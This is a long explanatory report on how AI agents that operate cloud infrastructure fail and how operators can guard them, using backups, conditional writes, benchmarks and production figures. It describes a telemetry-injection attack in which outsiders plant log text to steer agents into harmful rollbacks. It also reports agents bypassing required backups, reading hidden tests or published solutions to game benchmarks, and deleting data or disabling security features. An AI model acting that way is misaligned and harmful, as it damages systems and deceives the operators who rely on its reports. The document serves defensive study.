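The usual remedy is to keep the backup under separate credentials. The shop could open a second cloud account for backups and have that account fetch a copy of the database every night. The production servers, and any agent working on them, would not have a password for the second account. If the production account has to send the copies itself, its credentials should let it add files but not change or delete them.

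At PocketOS, a nightly copy of this kind would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, instead of the three months missing from the backup that Crane first restored. The Supabase developer would have had a complete copy instead of a partial one. Grigorev's new S3 backups are closer to this kind of copy, because they don't depend on Terraform and S3 keeps earlier versions of deleted files. But they are still in the same AWS account, so an agent with full access to it could delete them on purpose, though a single mistaken `destroy` would be unlikely to.

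Some backups should also be at a different company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that a $124 billion fund lost its infrastructure at Google Cloud. Copies in more than one region didn't prevent the loss, but a backup with another provider saved the fund's data. In a note added later, The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account on 20 May 2026. A small business that doesn't want to pay for a second provider can still export a small database every night at very little cost.

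Owners also can't rely on the hosting company to recover deleted data. Railway recovered PocketOS's data but turned down all three customers who had wiped their databases with Prisma. It told them that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions" and that they should have switched on backups. When bushmasterhtps asked about internal snapshots, Railway replied that it wouldn't make any available. Railway hasn't explained why it treated PocketOS differently. This may be because PocketOS lost a whole volume, which Railway's offsite backups cover, or because Crane complained very publicly.

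### Testing a restore

Grigorev now has a program that tests his backups every night. At about 03:00 it creates a new database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It then runs a query that counts the rows in one table. If the query works, the program stops the new database but doesn't delete it, so he pays only for storage and has a recent copy ready to start. The program also deletes the previous night's copy.

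The test catches a damaged backup or one that AWS failed to create. A successful query is only weak evidence of a good backup, because counting the rows of an empty table also succeeds and returns zero. The program should compare the count with that of the live database and check the date of the newest record. With such a check, yura250292 would have learned long before 22 May that there was no backup.

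A successful restore also doesn't show that the backup would still exist if the original were deleted. Grigorev could have successfully restored his snapshots every night before the accident, because the database was still there. To check whether backups remain after a deletion, an operator has to create a small test database with the same settings, let it make a backup, delete it the way an agent might, and then try to restore it. This test would have shown Grigorev that deleting the database also deletes its snapshots. Crane could have learned the same about Railway's volume backups with an empty volume and an hour's work.

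## Outdated checks, lost replies and false telemetry

The database deletions of 2026 began with commands aimed at the wrong target. Even a permitted, correctly aimed and properly checked action can do harm if the information behind it is out of date or false. On 19 October 2025, ordinary automation at AWS, with no language model involved, replaced a list of network addresses with an older one, which a clean-up program then deleted. This prevented programs from opening new connections to DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's northern Virginia region for almost three hours.

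### The planner and its workers

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, which returns the numerical address of a load balancer. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and AWS constantly changes their DNS records as it adds machines or avoids faulty ones.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two programs divide this work. The planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each of the service's names and how much traffic each balancer should get. Workers, which AWS calls Enactors, apply the plan by changing the DNS records. Three of them do the same job independently in three zones, so updates continue if one fails.

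Before starting on a plan, a worker checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the names one by one, waiting and retrying if another worker is updating the same name. The worker usually finishes before the result of the check is outdated.

On 19 October it took much longer. With made-up plan numbers, the sequence was:

1. Worker A picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts.
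2. A has to wait for its turn several times in a row. Meanwhile, the planner produces many newer plans.
3. Worker B applies plan 145 to every name and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
4. A finally gets its turn at the region's main name and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age. The main name now has no addresses.

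Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, adds that during the outage DNS returned a successful reply with no addresses in it, rather than an error. A monitor that only counted DNS errors would have missed the problem.

### Why people had to repair it

The workers were still running, so the next plan should have restored the addresses, but a safeguard meant to make rollback easy prevented this. Whenever a worker switched a name to a new plan, it also saved a pointer to the previously active plan. Both changes were in one transaction, so they had to succeed or fail together. Because the active plan had been deleted, the pointer had no target. The workers' code couldn't handle this, and every new plan failed.

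Engineers then had to find the fault and fix it by hand. Hundreds of alarms went off, and Howard's team needed 15 minutes to find the one that identified the cause. The plans had long random identifiers that were hard for tired people to compare. Many repair tools also relied on the workers, which had failed, so the engineers fixed some of the tools first. They restored the DNS records after two hours and 37 minutes. Some customers had to wait another 15 minutes because their systems had stored the empty reply.

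*aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a commentary on Howard's talk, points out that every mechanism involved was meant to improve reliability: the spare workers, the lock that made them take turns, the clean-up, the transaction and the rollback pointer. Each was a sensible design decision, so an operator who adds another safeguard to an agent should test it together with the existing ones, including when one of them is slow or has failed.

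Ordinary tests rarely catch such faults, because the faults appear only when events happen in an unlikely order. After the outage, AWS built a formal model, a mathematical description that lets software search through the possible orders. The original design turned out to be sound, but small later changes had introduced the fault, so a thorough review at the start would have missed it.

### Checking again at the moment of writing

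*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a simplified model built independently of AWS. In the model, the race condition can occur only if a worker receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in separate steps, because another worker can then act between them. Combining the steps into one would prevent this but force the other workers to wait for the slowest, which is why designers split such work up.

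A narrower remedy is to make the check part of the write. Worker A would request that the DNS service apply plan 110 only if the plan in force is older than 110. The service would compare the numbers and make the change in a single operation, so no other change could happen between the two steps. With plan 145 in force, it would reject the request. The clean-up needs a similar condition so that it deletes a plan only if no name is using it. Either condition would have kept the addresses in place, but with only the clean-up condition, DynamoDB would have run on an old plan until the next update.

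The workers already used a conditional write for their lock. Each batch of changes succeeded only if the worker still held the lock for that name. The condition did not check whether the plan was still current.

AWS switched off the automation worldwide while it worked on a fix, and it promised further protections against applying incorrect plans. In the meantime the existing addresses stayed in place, which DynamoDB could tolerate. According to Howard, AWS had fixed and validated the code by 22 October and deployed it in every region by 28 October.

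Agents are more exposed to outdated checks than these workers, because a model may reason for several minutes and a person may take longer to approve its plan. Suppose version 41 of the shop's checkout program is failing. At 14:00 an agent proposes returning to version 40, and software confirms that 41 is running. At 14:10 an engineer releases version 42, which fixes the fault. At 14:20 a colleague approves the agent's proposal, and the rollback removes the fix. The control plane would have rejected the rollback if the request had included the condition "only if version 41 is running".

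The same applies to permissions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested software that rechecks an agent's authority just before each action. The software rejected all 112 test requests that relied on outdated authority. The requests were scripted, so the result shows that the recheck works but not how often real agents would need it.

Some conditions are hard to check as part of a write. The control plane can compare a version number in the same operation, but spare capacity depends on measurements from many machines. The operator can measure capacity immediately before the change and let the approval expire after, say, 60 seconds. This leaves less time for the check to become outdated, but it still can. Another agent may also act during those seconds, which is why Google's Actus checks for concurrent actions and STRATUS allows only one agent to write.

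### A lost reply and a repeated change

A change can succeed without the agent finding out. If the control plane carries out the request but the connection fails before the reply arrives, the agent sees only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never reached the control plane.

Suppose the program between the shop's agent and RDS offers an operation called "add 100 GiB". The agent calls it on a 500 GiB disk, RDS enlarges the disk to 600 GiB, and the reply is lost. The agent tries again. RDS rejects further storage changes while it optimises the disk, but if the program keeps retrying, the second increase goes through once optimisation ends. The disk then has 700 GiB, and RDS can't shrink it in place.

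If the operation is "set size to 600 GiB", repeating it does no harm. The disk is already that size, so the second request changes nothing or RDS rejects it. An operation f is idempotent if running it twice gives the same result as running it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

For "add 100", f(f(500)) = 700 but f(500) = 600, so the operation isn't idempotent. For "set to 600", both are 600.

The limits in the agent's specification might not stop the repeated increase. The second increase is 17 per cent, below the 20 per cent limit. The limit of one change in 72 hours would stop it only if the program counts every request it sends. A program that counts only confirmed successes would record no earlier change.

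An idempotent request can still do harm if it arrives late. Suppose an agent sets the checkout servers' connection limit to 80 and the reply is lost. An engineer notices that the database is overloaded and lowers the limit to 50. The agent then repeats "set to 80" and undoes the engineer's fix. The updates in the DynamoDB outage were also idempotent. Applying plan 110 twice in a row would have been harmless, but applying it after plan 145 was not. A retry therefore needs a condition, such as "set to 80 only if the limit is still what it was before the first attempt".

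Many actions, such as sending an email or launching a server, can't be expressed as setting a final value. For these, the agent's software can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one action. The receiving service stores the key and doesn't repeat the action if the same key arrives again. This works only if the service supports such keys and stores them for longer than the agent keeps retrying.

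### Tests of checking before a retry

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper, a small program that handles uncertain replies for the agent. After a timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the outside system's state. If the intended change is there, it reports success. If the change is missing, it resends the request with the same idempotency key. If the state is unclear, it waits and checks again. It allows at most one retry per action.

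Someone has to write a complete definition of success for each action. For an invoice, checking that a database row exists isn't enough, because the row may lack an amount. For the disk, the wrapper should check that the size is 600 GiB, not just that the disk changed recently.

The tests used a simulator and one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In the first task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the second, it had to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts after a request, delays before a change became visible, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. At the high fault level, for example, the probability of a timeout was 35 per cent. Mansoor and colleagues ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent repeated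 an action that should have happened once:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer task, retry without checking | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Customer task, check before retry | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Invoice task, retry without checking | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| Invoice task, check before retry | 0% | 16% | 20% |

The wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task at the high fault level from 64 to 100 per cent. On the invoice task, both methods succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. Checking only the final result would therefore have missed most of the repeated invoice actions.

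These results probably overstate the benefit for a careful agent. The comparison agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, whereas a capable model might check the state without being told to. The samples are also small. Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in repeated actions as significant in every setting, but by their own figures, the reductions on the customer task at low and medium fault levels fall just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622).

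A separate test compared the wrapper with a version that checks the state but never retries. On the customer task at the medium fault level, the agent without checks succeeded in about 58 per cent of runs and repeated an action in 42 per cent. With checks and retries, it succeeded in 72 per cent and repeated an action in 28 per cent. With checks alone, it succeeded in 80 per cent and repeated an action in 20 per cent. Every retry creates another opportunity for a fault. For a change that is expensive to repeat, such as a disk increase, it may be better to check the state and then ask a person than to retry.

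The check itself can read outdated information. If the wrapper reads the disk size from a copy that is a minute behind, it finds 500 GiB, treats the first request as failed and sends another. If both requests carry the same idempotency key, the service won't increase the disk a second time. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key partly from the time, rounded to a period. If the agent itself starts the action again in the next period, the request may get a new key, in which case the service will treat it as new.

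### Measurements that condemn healthy machines

Agents decide what to do largely from telemetry (the logs, measurements and request records that systems produce about themselves). *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62 per cent of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56 per cent couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output.

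Telemetry can be false without anyone tampering with it. A few hours after the DynamoDB failure, AWS was launching new machines faster than it could configure their network connections. Its load balancers' health checks tested some machines before their connections were ready, so healthy machines failed the checks, passed them a little later, and sometimes failed again. Automation removed the machines from service when they failed and put them back when they passed.

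This extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Some customers' connections failed because too few machines remained. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover and put all the healthy machines back into service, which ended the connection errors.

AWS responded by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This limit helps even if the measurements are wrong. If an agent at the shop may drain only one of the four checkout cells, a faulty monitor that reports all four as broken can lead it to remove a quarter of the capacity, but not all of it.

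### Telemetry that outsiders can influence

Outsiders can also deliberately influence telemetry. Logs record details of the requests a service receives, so anyone who can send a request partly controls those details. An agent that later reads the logs may treat those details as evidence about the system.

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (AIOps is AI for IT operations), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider with no access to a system could use false telemetry to make the system's agent choose a harmful repair. They used three test applications from AIOpsLab, two kinds of agent, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three kinds of harmful repair, such as rolling back to a software version with known security holes. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed the repair the attacker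 intended.

The attacks succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on average. The rate ranged from 82 to 97 per cent across applications, partly because some logs preserve outsiders' text more faithfully than others. It was 84 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 96 per cent with GPT-4o. Another language model judged the results, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

A person may still reject an agent's proposal before it becomes a change. But the agents often added accurate details about the system, such as the exact version of the web server, to the false explanation. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct and might trust the rest.

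Most of the guardrails in an action catalogue would also allow such a repair. Returning to an earlier version is a normal operation on a permitted target. A staged change would look healthy and verification would show normal response times, because a version with a security hole serves customers as well as any other. GuardedAct would run a configuration rollback without approval, since it treats that action as highly reversible.

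Both tested models are now old, and the results suggest that better models are harder to mislead. But resistance alone isn't enough, because an attacker can try many times. If a newer model rejected 95 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 would still be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Pasquini and colleagues also report that their misleading data consistently got past three existing tools for detecting malicious prompts.

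### Removing outsiders' text before the agent reads it

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes from the telemetry any text that outsiders could have written. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends marked test input to the application and searches the telemetry for the marks. It then builds templates that identify the fields where the marks appeared, and the researchers recommend that people check these templates. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

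When the agent later requests a log, the software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one user or a thousand caused the errors. The original logs remain available to engineers.

With the defence in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded, and the researchers found that the agents did their normal work about as well as before. They argue that diagnosis rarely depends on what a user typed. But if checkout fails only for customers with an apostrophe in their name, the labels hide the pattern, and an engineer has to look at the original log.

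The defence can fail if the setup misses a field or if a log has no regular structure. It also covers only telemetry, so it doesn't protect an agent that reads a falsified manual or uses a malicious tool. The researchers tested the defence by rerunning their earlier attacks, which they hadn't designed to defeat it. A determined attacker would look for a field that the templates don't cover.

Later work assumes that telemetry isn't fully trustworthy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a channel that an adversary can write to and cites the success of AIOpsShield. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), on agents that investigate break-ins, proposes separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies. Software would shorten and mark the client's text before the model reads it, with an instruction to treat it as data. The prototype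 separates the fields only when it links related events. AIOpsShield protects better than such an instruction because it replaces the text, so the model never receives the original.

An operator can add limits that don't depend on telemetry. The shop could keep a list of earlier versions with no known security holes and allow rollbacks only to those. An agent that believed a false log entry could then still choose a useless rollback, but not one that reopened an old hole.

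### When the safety check fails

Ma and colleagues found that when a protection service such as a backup or an access check failed while an agent was working, the agent carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 test runs.

When an ordinary tool fails, it is useful for an agent to find another way to finish its task. If the shop's agent can't read a log through one program, it should try another. But if the backup service fails before the agent deletes a table of old orders, the same persistence may lead it to skip the backup, even if its instructions require one.

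Software outside the model has to block a deletion if it can't find a recent snapshot. It has to check for the snapshot at the time of deletion, since one found earlier may have expired while the agent was trying alternatives. Every deletion path has to go through this check, or the agent may find one that bypasses it.

Ma and colleagues tested enforcement of this kind in a separate experiment. Agents acted without the required protection 97 times in the 288 runs without enforcement, and never in the 576 runs with it. Some agents also completed more tasks safely when the software helped them find a permitted alternative instead of only blocking them. For example, the agent could copy the orders table with a different backup tool, and the gate would accept the copy after confirming it was complete.

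Failing closed protects against a missing answer but not against a wrong one. During the DynamoDB outage, AWS's Support Center moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed it to bypass its account information system if that system didn't respond properly. But the system returned invalid answers, which caused the Support Center to lock out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A backup service could make the opposite mistake and report success after saving an empty file, so the gate should check the snapshot's size as well as its age.

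A gate that fails closed also has to keep working during an outage, or it will block urgent repairs. For this reason, AWS's DNS workers had as few dependencies as possible. Other AWS teams use DynamoDB for locks, but the DNS workers couldn't, because they might have to repair DynamoDB itself. A gate for database changes shouldn't keep its rules in the database it protects. Engineers also need a way to make changes themselves if the gate is down, with credentials that agents can't use and tools that don't depend on the gate.

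## How reliably agents repair infrastructure in tests and in production

False or outdated information can make any agent choose a harmful repair, but agents also make mistakes even when the information is good. How often they do affects how much an operator can reasonably let them do without approval. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this on running systems with real faults, and a few companies have published figures from production.

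### Twelve tasks on running machines

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five command-line agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, on 12 infrastructure tasks. Pairing the agents with different models gave 18 combinations. Each combination had three attempts at every task, or 36 in all.

The tasks ran on containers (isolated packages of software), groups of virtual machines or physical servers, depending on the fault. Restoring power to a server, for example, required a physical machine. Other tasks included removing a crashed machine from a database cluster, repairing a degraded disk array and setting up a new storage system.

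The agents had full administrator rights and no human help, and usually had 30 minutes. They had no action catalogue and needed no approval, so the results show what agents do without most of the safeguards used in production. Every attempt started on a freshly built system with the same fault. When the attempt ended, hidden software checked the system. If the agent had damaged the system so badly that the checks couldn't run, the attempt scored zero.

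### How InfraBench scores a repair

Ten of the tasks have several separately scored checks, and an attempt's score is

score = total weight of the checks passed ÷ total weight of all checks

The weight of each check is (1 − p) + 0.1, where p is the share of all attempts that passed it. Suppose a task has three checks that 95 per cent of attempts pass and one that 10 per cent pass. The easy checks weigh 0.15 each and the hard one weighs 1.0, for a total of 1.45. An attempt that passes only the three easy checks scores 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 0.31. The other two tasks are scored pass or fail.

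These weights separate strong agents from weak ones, but they don't measure harm. If one of the easy checks is that no data was lost, an attempt that destroys data and passes everything else still scores 1.30 ÷ 1.45 = 0.90. The share of perfect attempts is therefore more useful to an operator than the average score. Here are six of the 18 combinations, including the best and the worst:

| Agent and model | Average score | Perfect attempts | Tasks with at least one perfect attempt |
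|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 89.2% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok 4.5 | 84.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 83.1% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Qoder CLI, Kimi K2.7 Code | 68.9% | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.5% | 36.1% | 50.0% |

The best combination left something wrong in eight of its 36 attempts. There were only 12 tasks, so a different selection could easily change the order of the leaders, but the gap between the newest models and Sonnet 4.6 is large even among runs that used Claude Code.

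More expensive agents weren't reliably better at repairs. All 36 attempts cost about $58 with Fable 5 and $15 with Grok 4.5. The most expensive combination, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash, cost $194 and was perfect in 63.9 per cent of attempts. Long runs were one reason for high costs. One attempt took 1,630 steps, so an operator should limit steps as well as time.

### A repair that fails after a restart

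Gao and colleagues sorted the checks into three groups. Functional checks test whether the service works again, and agents passed 91.5 per cent of them (1,276 of 1,395). Durability checks test whether the repair still holds after a restart or after the configuration is reapplied, and agents passed 80.9 per cent (131 of 162). Cleanup checks look for leftovers such as old settings, and agents passed 38.9 per cent (189 of 486). The groups cover different mixes of tasks, so the figures don't track the same repairs through three stages.

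In one task, a wrong network setting has split Cassandra, a database that runs on several machines, into parts that can't reach each other. An agent can correct the active setting with a command, which reconnects the machines and gets the database working. But the operating system reads its network settings from a file when it starts, so unless the agent also corrects the file, the next restart brings back the wrong setting and splits the database again.

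Most agents avoided this mistake. Sixteen of the 18 combinations got full marks on the task in all three attempts, and the other two averaged 0.92. In production, the mistake could be hard to trace because the restart might come three weeks later, during a routine security update, and the engineer on duty would probably suspect the update.

InfraBench restarts the repaired service to test whether a repair lasts. An operator who doesn't want to interrupt a live service could restart one of several servers, or have software compare the active settings with the saved ones.

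### Unfinished work after the repair

The low cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it doesn't give a general failure rate. In one, agents had to correct the settings of a program that schedules computing jobs, and they passed 188 of 432 cleanup checks. The other is based on a real incident at a university computing centre that uses Pelican, software for sharing scientific data. After somebody rebuilt a server, its new identity didn't match the one in a central registry, so users couldn't fetch data.

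Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped there, although the approved key was still the old one. Others corrected the key but cut off another server. The strongest attempts restored everything and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one of the 54 recorded attempts removed it.

A leftover marker can matter because other software may rely on it. Google's Actus, for example, checks that each action relates to an open incident. If an agent never closes the incident, that check would keep allowing changes long after the repair. Still, the scoring probably exaggerates the marker's importance, since several strong combinations averaged only 0.50 on this task.

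Gao and colleagues left the grading instructions out of the agents' prompts, so some agents may have stopped early because they didn't know the marker mattered. An operator can give the agent a closing checklist and use software that records the repair as finished only once the leftovers are gone.

Agents also destroyed evidence while looking for the fault. In one task, they had to recover a database whose latest changes were in a separate log. Opening the database could make it process that log and discard information needed for the recovery. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. Diagnosis can itself destroy data, so an operator should copy a damaged database before an agent opens it.

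### What 27 flagged commands prove

Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' commands for seven kinds of risk. The review covered 16,511 commands from 515 attempts and produced 27 flags in 16 attempts. Twenty-two of the flagged commands looked for the benchmark's hidden tests or answers. One agent ran the grading script, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues kept these attempts in the results, so some scores may be too high.

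Only five flags concerned risks to the system itself. Three were for destructive file operations, including deleting live Cassandra data and wiping a machine to make it rejoin its cluster. The other two were for disabling AppArmor, a Linux security feature that restricts what programs can do, across a whole cluster because one of its rules was in the way.

A flag from the reviewing model is a reason to look at the command, but it doesn't prove harm. Deleting a file may be right in one situation and disastrous in another, and the model may misjudge the situation. Proving harm requires checking the resulting state, for example whether the original data is still there.

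The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues kept only the positive findings, so an unflagged command may be one that nobody reviewed. For one combination, they had the log of only one of 36 attempts. The review also seems to have missed real damage. It flagged destructive file operations in only two combinations, although 13 had lost recovery evidence by opening the database too early. Opening the database looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what it does to the database's log.

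The review raised 27 flags in 16,511 commands, a rate of 0.16 per cent. Counted by attempt, the rate is 3.1 per cent (16 of 515). The per-command rate understates the risk, because one command is enough to delete a database and an agent may run dozens of harmless ones first. The review also took place after the tests, so it couldn't have stopped any of the commands.

### Why the best of three attempts says little

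In the table, Kimi K2.7 Code produced a perfect result at least once in 75 per cent of the tasks, but only 55.6 per cent of its attempts were perfect. The second rate is the one that matters to an operator who lets an agent work unattended. The two rates can differ widely. If an agent succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts but only a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of succeeding in all three.

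An operator can benefit from the best of three attempts only if they know which one was best. InfraBench determines this with hidden checks, but live systems seldom have checks as thorough. Each attempt in the test also started from a fresh copy of the fault, whereas a second attempt in production starts from the state the first one left.

Repeated attempts can show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) tested an agent on 278 tasks in a cloud provider's web console. The agent completed 63.5 per cent of them in a single run and 75.2 per cent in at least one of three runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, the second figure would have been about 95 per cent. The agent kept failing the same tasks, often because the test account lacked something the task required.

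Fable 5's failures in InfraBench were similarly concentrated. It was perfect in 28 of 30 attempts on ten tasks and never perfect on the other two. An operator might therefore let an agent handle some kinds of repair alone and bar it from others. But three attempts per task are too few to decide this, because an agent with a true success rate of 37 per cent would still succeed three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

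### Two failures a month

High success rates can still produce regular failures. Suppose the online shop's agent carries out 200 actions a month and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The expected number of failures is

200 × 0.01 = 2 a month

If the failures are independent, the chance of a month without any is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent.

The cost depends on which actions fail. Suppose 190 of the 200 are easy to reverse, such as moving traffic, and a mistake costs $100 in lost sales and an engineer's time. The other ten delete old data, and a mistake costs $50,000. The expected monthly cost is then

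190 × 0.01 × $100 = $190 for the reversible actions, and
10 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $5,000 for the deletions.

The deletions make up 5 per cent of the actions but 96 per cent of the expected cost. On average, the shop would lose data it needs once every ten months. Spending three minutes checking each deletion would take an engineer half an hour a month. Checking the other 190 actions would take nine and a half hours and could save at most $190.

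Repairing mistakes afterwards is a poor substitute for these checks. *Agent System Operations* (2026) compared ways of supervising an agent in 96 test cases. When software corrected the result only after the agent had finished, half the runs still contained an unsafe operation, because some effects were irreversible. When software also looked for mistakes during the run, 12.5 per cent of runs contained one.

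### Live faults in SREGym

In InfraBench, agents work on one fault in an otherwise quiet system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds the kind of distraction found in a busy production system. It contains 90 problems in test applications that run on Kubernetes and receive simulated customer traffic. The faults include wrong settings, software bugs, overload and damaged disks, and some problems combine several faults.

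In half the tests, software also caused brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a restarting pod or a few lost messages. Every five minutes it introduced two kinds of disturbance, each lasting two minutes. Clark and colleagues call this noise. An agent should recognise that it is harmless and keep looking for the fault.

The agent first submits a diagnosis. A language model compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the right component and whether it blamed a healthy one. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are favourable. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, this method agreed with a human expert 95 per cent of the time.

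The agent then attempts a repair. Ordinary software checks whether the fault is gone, whether customers' requests succeed and whether the system is healthy. Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. The first figure in each cell is without noise and the second is with it:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
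| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues attribute the 78.5 per cent to STRATUS's ability to undo a repair and try again. Several of them helped develop STRATUS, but the results of the noisy tests were unfavourable to it, since its repair rate fell by 17 percentage points while Claude Code's hardly changed.

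These models are no longer the strongest. In InfraBench, Fable 5 scored far higher than Sonnet 4.6 with the same agent software, so newer models would probably do better in SREGym too.

### Why repairs failed in SREGym

A correct diagnosis helped but didn't guarantee a repair. Agents that had found the cause repaired the fault in 68 to 89 per cent of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model and on the noise. Agents with a wrong diagnosis still succeeded in 22 to 62 per cent of runs. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause, and sometimes they noticed that the fault persisted and tried something else. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 1.9 repair attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one.

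An agent can make a successful repair despite misdiagnosing the fault, which can cause trouble later. In runs without noise, Claude Code made a successful repair 75.6 per cent of the time, but it both made a successful repair and diagnosed the fault correctly only 60.7 per cent of the time. Its incident report would therefore have given engineers the wrong cause in about a fifth of its successful repairs.

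The most common mistake was to stop at the first plausible fault. In one problem, the customer-facing part of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither STRATUS nor Claude Code inspected that part. STRATUS blamed a low memory limit on a different program, but raising that limit would not fix the errors customers saw.

Agents sometimes kept their first explanation even after finding the right one. In one problem, a program kept crashing because somebody had changed its database password. One agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password, but still concluded that the program was short of memory.

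Agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds not found in earlier benchmarks. Without noise, Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis and repair was 60.8 per cent on problems from older benchmarks and 28.2 per cent on the new ones. With noise, its rate on the new problems rose to 48.7 per cent. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so the increase mostly reflects the uncertainty of results from only 13 problems.

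One of the new problems is a retry storm. A hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second, and its programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply before they try again, up to 30 times. If a brief shortage of processor time delays the replies, each request may go out 31 times, raising the load to as many as 93,000 requests a second. The retries keep the application overloaded after the shortage has ended, which engineers call a metastable failure.

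To end such a failure, an agent usually has to correct the settings, remove whatever limits the system's capacity, and restart the programs to clear the backlog. No agent identified both the trigger and the capacity limit, but some still repaired the system by correcting a setting and restarting. In a related problem, an agent saw a delay between two programs and blamed a network rule that didn't exist. It proposed changes to that rule and never restarted anything.

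The agents also failed to recognise a damaged disk. The database reported errors reading its files, but the agents blamed the application, its users or a lost connection. None suggested testing the disk. Restarting the database may appear to fix the problem, because the disk fails only intermittently.

### Error rates that operators report

Test applications have no real customers, and nobody can see from a success rate whether a failed repair was harmless or made the outage worse. Production figures could fill this gap. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, classified 1,794 studies and found 88 about AI agents that help operate cloud systems. He discusses four in production use:

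| System | Reported results |
|---|---|
| KRCA | Accuracy of 0.88 for the faulty service and 0.79 for the type of failure; diagnosis time down 77.3% over six months |
| XiHe | Accuracy of 94.6%; time to find the cause down 25.8%; more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months |
| OncallX | Response in 21 seconds; triage, or sorting by urgency and type, in 4 seconds |
| DualLane | 96.5% accuracy in offline tests; 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year in use |

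KRCA and XiHe look for causes, and OncallX's figures measure speed. Their results are evidence that agents help engineers investigate, but they don't show how often repairs succeed or do harm.

DualLane's figure of 7.1 per cent looks closer to what an operator needs. DualLane handles frequent requests with plans that its developers validated in advance, much like an action catalogue. But Balasubramanian doesn't state what the percentage counts. If 7.1 per cent of changes to live systems were wrong, an agent that made 200 changes a month would get about 14 wrong. If the figure is the share of all recorded errors that the agent caused, the agent could have made far fewer errors. If it counts wrong answers to engineers' questions, it may include no harmful changes at all. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 3.5 per cent error rate in offline tests, because the two may count different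 things.

The mapping study can't settle such questions because it relies on abstracts, which a language model helped to classify. Companies tend to put their best results in the abstract and leave definitions for the body of the paper.

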